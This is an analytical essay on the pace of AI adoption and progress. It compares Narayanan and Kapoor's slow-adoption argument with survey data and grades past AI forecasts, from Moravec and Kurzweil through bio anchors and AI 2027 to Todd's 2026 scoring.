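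Vaccine regulators could rely on trials, which can show whether fewer vaccinated people fall ill, but officials who have to judge a new AI model have no equally well-established test. An emergency procedure for AI would therefore need agreed tests and trained staff as well as legal powers, and governments can prepare all of these in advance.

### The argument that effects wait for adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think institutions should be judged against AI's effects rather than the growth of AI itself. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers first invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products, and whole industries reorganise to use them well. Each stage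 has its own speed limit, which faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove.

Electric motors are the classic example of slow adoption. Factory owners who replaced their steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains sooner.

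*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that adoption would be slow even if AI learned to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems caused by the delay are obvious. Even if an AI designed an excellent replacement tomorrow, installing it would require money, testing and agreement among many organisations.

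Existing rules also apply to AI without new legislation. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis already has to consider medical-device rules, professional codes and the risk of being sued. In such fields a slow regulator delays the use of AI instead of falling behind it. Amodei accepts this for medicine and worries that agencies built for a slower pace will delay new cures.

Some of the evidence for slow adoption is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to a reasoning model automatically when a question seems to need one, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. A barrier that a company can remove by redesigning its product is much weaker than one that requires a hospital to retrain its staff. In *Arvind Narayanan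 on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades.

### Who uses AI in 2026

Recent surveys mostly support the view that adoption is gradual. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and use at work is rising gradually. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

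The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because the Census counts businesses, so a corner shop and a bank count as one each, while Gallup counts people, many of whom work for large employers. Employees can also use a chatbot even if their company hasn't formally adopted AI.

Neither survey measures how intensively people use AI. A programmer who runs ten agents all day counts as one daily user, just like a colleague who asks a chatbot to correct an email. The leading AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year, far faster than the number of users could have, so spending per customer must have risen quickly. Heavy use is probably concentrated in a few occupations, above all programming. Rules that take two or three years to make may still arrive in time for most industries, but programmers may need help with retraining or lost work much sooner.

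### Uses that need no wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that cyberattacks don't have to wait for whole industries to reorganise. A small group with one capable model can attack thousands of organisations, none of which has to adopt anything. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust to AI, but it also helps attackers, because defenders are ordinary organisations whose networks stay exposed while they buy new tools, train staff and test patches.

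Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of restricting AI companies. They want strong justification for measures that act on expected harm, burden people who didn't cause it or bypass normal procedures. The June order did all three. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions can work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons rely on the difficulty of building them without enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match a leading AI model within months.

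A delay of a few months could still be useful. Six months is about four times the 43 days that the median organisation takes to install a patch, so defenders could fix many flaws before attackers got an equally capable model. But defenders would have to use the time well, and resilience also depends on institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves blame the federal government's slowness for part of the failure to invest in resilience.

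AI research fits their argument less well, because the company that builds a model can also be the first to use it. Anthropic reports that its staff were copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023, and that by 2025 or 2026 they had agents that wrote entire files. They didn't need outside customers or a regulator's approval to make this change. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help.

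Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that hospitals, courts and offices still have to adopt a better model before it changes them. This is a good answer for most economic effects. It is less convincing for attacks, because criminals can use a better model as soon as they get one, and faster research lets them get one sooner. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

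Legislators can watch AI spread through hospitals and offices and adjust the rules as it does, but they cannot observe research inside a laboratory in the same way. The first public sign of a change there may be a much more capable model. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company.

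## Forecasts: what was predicted and how it turned out

Since 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their forecasts about chips and about AI's effects on society have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. Accurate forecasts would help institutions that act slowly, because a legislature that needs three years to make a rule could start three years before the rule is needed.

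### Matching computers to the brain

The earliest forecasts compared the brain's computing power with what a given sum of money would buy. In a 1998 article, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's power from that of the retina. He reckoned that the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

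In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a supercomputer to have enough power to match the human brain by 2010, and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Computers then improved faster than he had assumed. In 1998 he brought the date for cheap machines forward to the 2020s, even though he had raised his estimate of the power needed tenfold. He expected robots with human-level minds around 2040.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2019, and a machine to pass the Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, by 2029. He halved his estimate of the brain's power in 2005 and cut it to 10¹⁴ in 2024, but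 has kept the 2029 date.

By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second at 16-bit precision. That is very close to Moravec's requirement, in the decade he named, but less than a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's 1999 figure. Even allowing for inflation, $1,000 will not buy Kurzweil's figure until about 2040 if price-performance doubles every two years. His date for the Turing test looks better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute chats. Kurzweil's bet on the test requires two-hour interviews and is still open.

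Forecasts of when computers will match the human brain depend on how much computing power the brain has, which nobody knows. Kurzweil's highest and lowest estimates differ 200-fold, a gap that Moore's law would take about 15 years to cover. The forecasts also assume that suitable software will appear at about the same time as the hardware. A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn, and training a model takes far more computation than running it for a moment.

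### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead based a forecast on how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She estimated this using several comparisons with biology as "anchors". The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years). The highest was everything that nervous systems have computed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, for training neural networks of roughly the brain's size.

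Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford such a training run. Her median estimate was the early 2050s, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the simple form of the lowest anchor, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so she was right to give that anchor little weight.

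The forecast's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra's projections for spending and chip prices were close to what happened. But she had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI's data show it tripling every year. Over five years, the rate she assumed would multiply efficiency by 3.7, while tripling every year would multiply it by 243.

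Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain in efficiency of 68 per cent a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can work directly towards a narrow benchmark, but not towards a transformative system that nobody has built. The adjustment went the wrong way, because efficiency has improved faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

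An error of that size moves the forecast date by years. Suppose developers need ten billion times today's effective compute and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. They would get there in 15 years if algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year, and in just under ten if algorithms improved threefold a year. Davidson's later model, which added feedback from AI to research, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043.

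Nobody can yet tell how accurate Cotra's date is. Astral Codex Ten calls it about twenty years too late, but only in comparison with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### The predicted end of Moore's law

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for most of its history. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research once joked that the number of people predicting it doubles every two years. Some of these predictions were specific enough to check, and so were the industry's own plans.

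| Made in | By | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hoeneisen and Mead, Caltech | transistors cannot work much below 0.25 micrometres | chipmakers passed that size in the late 1990s |
| 2001 | the industry's joint roadmap | clock speeds of about 29 GHz in 2016 | about 4 GHz |
| 2005 | Gordon Moore | a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years | density growth slowed after about 15 years, short of a fundamental limit |
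| 2013 | Intel | 10-nanometre chips in 2015 | volume production in 2019 |
| 2013 | Robert Colwell, of the US defence research agency DARPA | Moore's law ends between 2020 and 2022 | density growth slowed sharply after 2020 |

The physicists who predicted limits too early had usually assumed that engineers would keep the existing design. The roadmap was too optimistic because it projected clock speeds forward just before Dennard scaling ended. Roadmaps are also partly targets for what suppliers must achieve to keep the trend going, so they are likely to be too optimistic once a trend starts to fail.

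Colwell's forecast was good, but anyone who had used it to predict that AI progress would slow would have been badly wrong, because companies made up for slower improvement in transistors by spending more.

### AI 2027 and its scores

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the best-known forecast of rapid change, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

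The title led many readers to think the group expected all this in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median was later. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, even though the event probably won't happen then. Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026, and by July new data had raised it to about 0.75. Events the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after its publication, would happen in May 2028 at a pace of 0.65 and in December 2027 at 0.75.

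| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 0.65, while weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The time-horizon forecast has two scores because the group published a graph with an error. The pace was 0.66 measured against the faulty graph and 1.04 measured against the trajectory the model should have produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can check the grading.

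### A model revised through 2026

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also maintains a mathematical model of AI progress and updates its forecasts every few months. One milestone in the model is an automated coder, which a leading AI company has when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which the company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

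| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| around January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| before November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the AI Futures Project (2026) gave several reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. The time horizons of new models were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. The second change was a judgement, and nobody knows the right threshold.

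Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a new method in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that interval at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, according to the AI Futures Project.

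The forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in spring 2026, a gain of 3. Growing from 3 to 19 takes 2.7 doublings, or 13 months. Todd reported at the time that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true uplift was nearer 1.6. Growing from that gain of 0.6 to 19 takes five doublings, or 25 months. An exaggerated staff survey could make the forecast date a year too early.

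The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. By their calculation, AI was already speeding up research as much as the AI 2027 scenario had projected for five months later, although most of the other quantities in the scenario had lagged behind its projections.

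Kokotajlo's dates for the most advanced AI have moved from 2027 to about 2030 and back within two years, though the definitions varied. Frequent revision is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but it makes the forecasts hard for a legislature to use, because a law takes longer to pass than these median forecasts have gone without changing.

### Superforecasters, researchers and sceptics

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in predicting political and economic events. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance on average,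 and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. They predicted about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 per cent. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, concluded that language models surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

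Researchers had done better over a broader set of questions. In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with what had happened and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right". Some milestones they expected early, including folding laundry, had not arrived, while others came sooner than expected.

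Sceptics' forecasts with specific dates have had mixed results so far. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt's prediction turned out to be right. In November 2025 Marcus predicted in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AI of general human ability would not arrive in 2027 and probably not this decade. That prediction is still open. Marcus cited Kokotajlo's shift to later dates in support, but Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again.

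According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected in 2025 that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. The institute reported in July 2026 that AI had matched the best human forecasters, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

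Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with superforecasters who had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone, and rarely updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI competed on the same questions at the same time. Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

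Recent sceptics expect less delay than earlier ones did. Ege Erdil, who helped to write Epoch AI's studies of data movement, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold in the large online shop Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

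### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with outcomes, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). It covers the previous 18 months and assesses his own article of March 2025, forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and several surveys and public predictions. The panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

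| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | lower than Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
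| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | – | $225 billion | open |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by end of 2027 | apparently September 2026 |

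The last row shows the largest error. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered that survey in December 2024. Less than two years later, AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote, and he said validation could take several years.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about how fast AI would advance, and AI experts as somewhat less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. By his count, three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

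He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to relate scores to capability, going from 10 to 20 per cent takes only slightly more progress than going from 2 to 4. If a score takes six months to double from 2 per cent, it will take about seven to double from 10. A forecaster who adds two points every six months would expect it to rise from 10 to only about 12 per cent in that time.

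### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Todd wrote after the outcomes were known, so he could have picked questions that supported his conclusion, even without meaning to. Timing adds another bias, because several questions still had two months to run when he wrote. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low before the year ends, but not too high. The superforecasters' $90 billion had already proved too low by July, while Todd's $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high, does not count as a miss. The benchmarks also tend to rise together, so several misses may reflect one mistake about AI's general pace.

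A survey with questions fixed in advance is less open to these problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. Respondents expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, where they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6, and on the hacking test Cybench, where they expected 62 and the result was 82. They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 per cent when the result was 81. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

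These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. Their success shows that the pace was predictable a year ahead, but not that forecasters in general predicted it well, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI benchmarks probably follow the field closely.

Other sets of questions lead to the opposite conclusion from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August, five had been settled, and only one of those, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of prominent ones will contain many that expected progress too soon.

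Both optimists and sceptics tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. When he asked how well AI would do in programming contests by 2027, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain any one result. If readers had judged their uncertainty correctly, about nine in ten ranges would contain the actual result.

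AI companies can also help make their own predictions come true. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it later announced that it had succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a benchmark score. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In an article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6 per cent.

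### Who was surprised in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled surprised people who follow AI professionally. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent forecasters of rapid progress, had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR found at about 4 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

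Mowshowitz was not surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same in public. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks many people had discounted the companies' statements too heavily and were now correcting that mistake. He still considers the AI Futures Project's new forecast somewhat too fast, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

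The size of the surprise depends on how accurate METR's estimate is. METR also considers 1.3 plausible, which would match the top of Greenblatt's range. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of task AI could reliably complete in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. If he is right, forecasts based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR used, could overestimate the pace of progress on messy work even if the index is accurate. His data cover only a few months and mostly one company, but they come from actual use, which most of the other forecasts leave out.

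### Forecasts of effects on society

Few people have made precise forecasts of how fast AI would change society, and those that exist don't show the same bias as the benchmark forecasts. In three cases, forecasters expected work to change faster than it did. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger also counts two predictions as misses: Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

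Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They slightly underestimated the share of work done with AI. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, but a few heavy users can account for much of that growth. Someone who underestimated AI's scores on the FrontierMath benchmark may therefore have been about right on how much AI would change offices and hospitals.

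Forecasts about governments are rarer still. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 post that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in October 2022. In AI 2027, the government begins to extend its influence over AI companies in early 2027, but the real government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Both times officials acted sooner than he expected, using export-control powers they already had. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and neither is evidence of how soon Congress will pass a new law.
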